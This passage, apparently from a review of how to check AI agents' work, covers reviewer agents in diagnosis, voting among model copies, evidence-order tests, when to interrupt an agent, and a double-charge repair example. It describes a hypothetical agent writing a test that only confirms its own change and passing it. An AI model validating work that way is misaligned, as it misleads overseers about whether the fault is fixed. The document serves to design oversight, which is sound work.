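The whole system raised accuracy by 12 to 51 points across five models, but most of that came from parts other than the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the 51-point gain, much of it from the changes that stopped it waiting. The system also gives the agent a library of findings that distinguish similar diseases. In a test with 200 cases, removing only the library lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, and removing only the reviewer lowered it by 3.5 to 9 points. With the reviewer in place, the models gave at most about half as many early wrong answers, but they left more cases unanswered.

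The reviewer lowered scores when the agent could not get more evidence. On exam-style questions that gave all the information at once, all five models scored 2 to 8 points higher without the reviewer. In the staged cases, the agent looked at another finding when the reviewer objected. It could not do that on the exam questions, where an answer the reviewer rejected counted as wrong. Residents who took a second look at the same written cases also gained little. A reviewer therefore seems most useful when an objection leads to a new test.

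Feng and colleagues also asked each model the same exam questions six times, without showing any run the others' answers, and took the most common answer to each. This raised accuracy by one to four points for four of the five models, but made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate (67.8% for one answer and 67.3% for six). A vote would have helped far more among six doctors who were each right two thirds of the time and made unrelated mistakes, so the runs evidently got many of the same questions wrong. A different model might make a better reviewer, but Lin and colleagues warn that separate agents may also share much of their training, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

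Copies are more useful for testing whether an answer depends on the order of the evidence. Researchers studying this in doctors had to show each order to different doctors, because a doctor who has read a case can't come to it fresh in another order. Feng and colleagues ran the same model on the same findings in different orders, and the outcome changed in 29% to 53% of comparisons. A developer could do this with an important case and treat a changed answer as a reason to investigate. An unchanged answer would be weaker evidence about whether it is right, because an agent can be consistently wrong, as Mehta and Datta's was on 21 of their questions.

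### Checks where mistakes are hard to undo

Some of the surgeons Moulton and colleagues interviewed always slowed down at risky steps, even when everything felt fine. An agent's developer can likewise plan checks in advance, based on how much harm a mistake could do at each step.

The agent's own estimate of its risk is not necessarily a better guide, because it can be wrong for the whole trajectory even when every step is perfectly calibrated. In the coin-flip example from Lin and colleagues, multiplying the two steps' chances gave a quarter, although the true figure was a half or zero.

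The correct calculation uses the chance that each step fails once all the earlier ones have succeeded, written *λ*. If a failed step can't be repaired, the reliability of a trajectory of *T* steps is

*R* = (1 − *λ*₁)(1 − *λ*₂) … (1 − *λ*_T_)

In the coin example, *λ*₁ is one half. *λ*₂ is 0 when both steps succeed on heads and 1 when they succeed on opposite sides, which gives the right answers. An agent that rates each step separately never estimates these values. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence on real tasks did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

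Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not be enough to decide when to step in. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it again, but one that emails the wrong person can't take the message back. To capture the difference, Lin and colleagues use a measure called intervention advantage, which they credit to Zhang and colleagues:

*A*ᵢ(*h*ₜ) = E[*U* | do(*i*), *h*ₜ] − E[*U* | continue, *h*ₜ]

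Here *h*ₜ is everything that has happened up to step *t*, *i* is a possible intervention such as asking a person, and *U* is how well the task turns out. E is the average over possible outcomes. The formula compares the expected result of intervening now with that of letting the agent continue. If *U* leaves out the burden of intervening, the advantage has to be larger than that burden.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's next action is a mistake, and a one-minute check would catch 70% of mistakes. If the mistake is opening the wrong file, which wastes one minute, the check saves an average of 0.07 minutes and isn't worth the minute it takes. If the mistake is sending a confidential email to the wrong person, which takes ten hours to deal with, the check saves an average of 42 minutes.

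Adding a reviewer can also make results worse when the risk of error is high. This happened on the exam questions, where the models often chose the wrong answer.

Nobody can calculate the advantage exactly for a real task, and Lin and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to estimate it. Jain proposes a simpler rule, under which the system blocks any consequential action until it has established every premise the action depends on, unless an expert overrides the block and accepts a recorded risk. The system asks a question only if the answer would change what to do. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher plans to move a student on because the student scores 85% on routine exercises. The plan assumes that these scores show understanding, so the system first asks for a short test in which the student explains the idea and applies it to a new problem.

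### When a fast model should stop and think

Some developers pair a fast model, which makes routine decisions, with a slower one that reasons at length. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) uses the video game Doom to study when the fast model should hand over to the slower one. The fast models choose between commands such as attacking, collecting an item or opening a door, and the main one takes about 0.03 seconds to choose.

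In a test on 600 recorded decisions, Bailo gave the slow model the 30% in which a fast model was least confident. With one version of a fast model called Laya, this raised accuracy from 56% to 75%, 15 points more than handing over a random 30%. The advantage fell to between 8 and 13 points in tests that guarded against picking the set-up with the best result. Laya's confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.89). For two other fast models (AUROCs of about 0.6), handing over the least confident decisions was no better than choosing at random, although both models were slightly more accurate than Laya.

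Laya's confidence depended mostly on the kind of situation it was in. It was right in 98% of fights and never right when it should have headed for the exit, and it was much more confident in fights. Within each kind of situation, its confidence separated good decisions from bad ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52). A developer who knew this might do nearly as well by ignoring confidence and using a fixed rule that hands over every decision except those about fights, much as surgeons plan in advance when to slow down.

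Bailo then had the models play 33 three-minute games. The slow model took over when the fast one was unsure or seemed stuck, and the game continued while the slow model ran. No version reached the exit. For comparison, Bailo replaced the slow model with a rule that always gave the command to explore. With the main fast model, the rule covered as much of the map as the slow model did and opened slightly more doors. The player died more often under the rule (2.7 times a game, against 1.3 with the slow model), but each version played only three games, so the difference could be chance.

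Thinking also took too long for the game. In the versions that stuck to the slow model's plans, that model was thinking for 38% to 70% of the game, and a plan typically started 9 to 29 seconds after the scene it was based on.

The slow model's reasoning went wrong most clearly at closed doors. In 17 of 25 failures there, it decided that it needed a key for an ordinary door. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, and the description of the game didn't show which ones were locked. The model could have settled this by trying the door, but not by thinking for longer. The program suggested trying the door, and the model took the suggestion once.

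### A worked example: customers charged twice

Suppose an online shop starts charging some customers twice, and an agent has to find the fault, repair it and refund the customers. It can read the code and the logs, and it has a test copy of the shop. Without checks, the job takes 40 steps at 10 cents each, or $4. The figures in this example are invented, except the cost of the written record, which is based on SLEUTH's running cost of 33% to 50% more than a standard agent's.

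The agent soon finds that last week's update makes the shop resend a payment request if the bank is slow to reply. This would explain the timing and fits most of the logs, but the real cause is another change in the same update, which makes the shop process some confirmed orders twice.

| Point in the task | Check | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Record facts with their sources, possible causes, and evidence for and against each | $1.60 |
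| Before changing the code | Reproduce the double charge in the test copy, then run a test that separates the two likeliest causes | $1.40 |
| Before accepting a cause | Have a fresh agent trace the fault without seeing the first one's conclusion | $1.50 |
| At step 70 of a maximum of 100 | Stop searching and give an engineer the best explanation and the open questions | Almost nothing, unless the explanation is wrong |
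| Before releasing the repair to everyone | Try it on 1% of customers for an hour | One hour's delay |
| Before sending refunds | Have an engineer approve the list | $15 for ten minutes |

The test before the code change is the most important check on the diagnosis. An agent that blames resent requests for the double charges could stop the shop from resending them, write a test that confirms this, and pass it. That test would show only that the agent made the change it intended, just as checking a drug's label doesn't show that the patient has the disease it treats. If the agent first turns off resending in the test copy and the double charges continue, its explanation is wrong, however well it fits the logs.

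The fresh agent should receive the customers' complaints, the logs and the code, but not the first agent's record. If it names a different cause, the first agent can test the two explanations. If it names the same cause, the first agent must still test it, because both agents may have stopped at the same suspicious change. Using a different model for the fresh agent would cost about the same and might make a shared mistake less likely.

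Reading logs and editing the test copy need no approval, since the agent can undo any mistake. Releasing the repair is riskier, but the shop can reverse it, so a trial on a few customers is enough. Refunds are hard to recover. If the refund list has a 10% chance of being seriously wrong and the engineer would catch 70% of such errors, the $15 review is worthwhile whenever a bad list would cost more than about $215.

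The three automated checks that cost money add $4.50, which roughly doubles the cost of running the agent. The engineer's ten minutes cost more than three times as much as those checks combined. Having the engineer instead spend one minute approving each of the agent's first 50 steps would cost $75, mostly to prevent mistakes that the agent could undo for a few cents.
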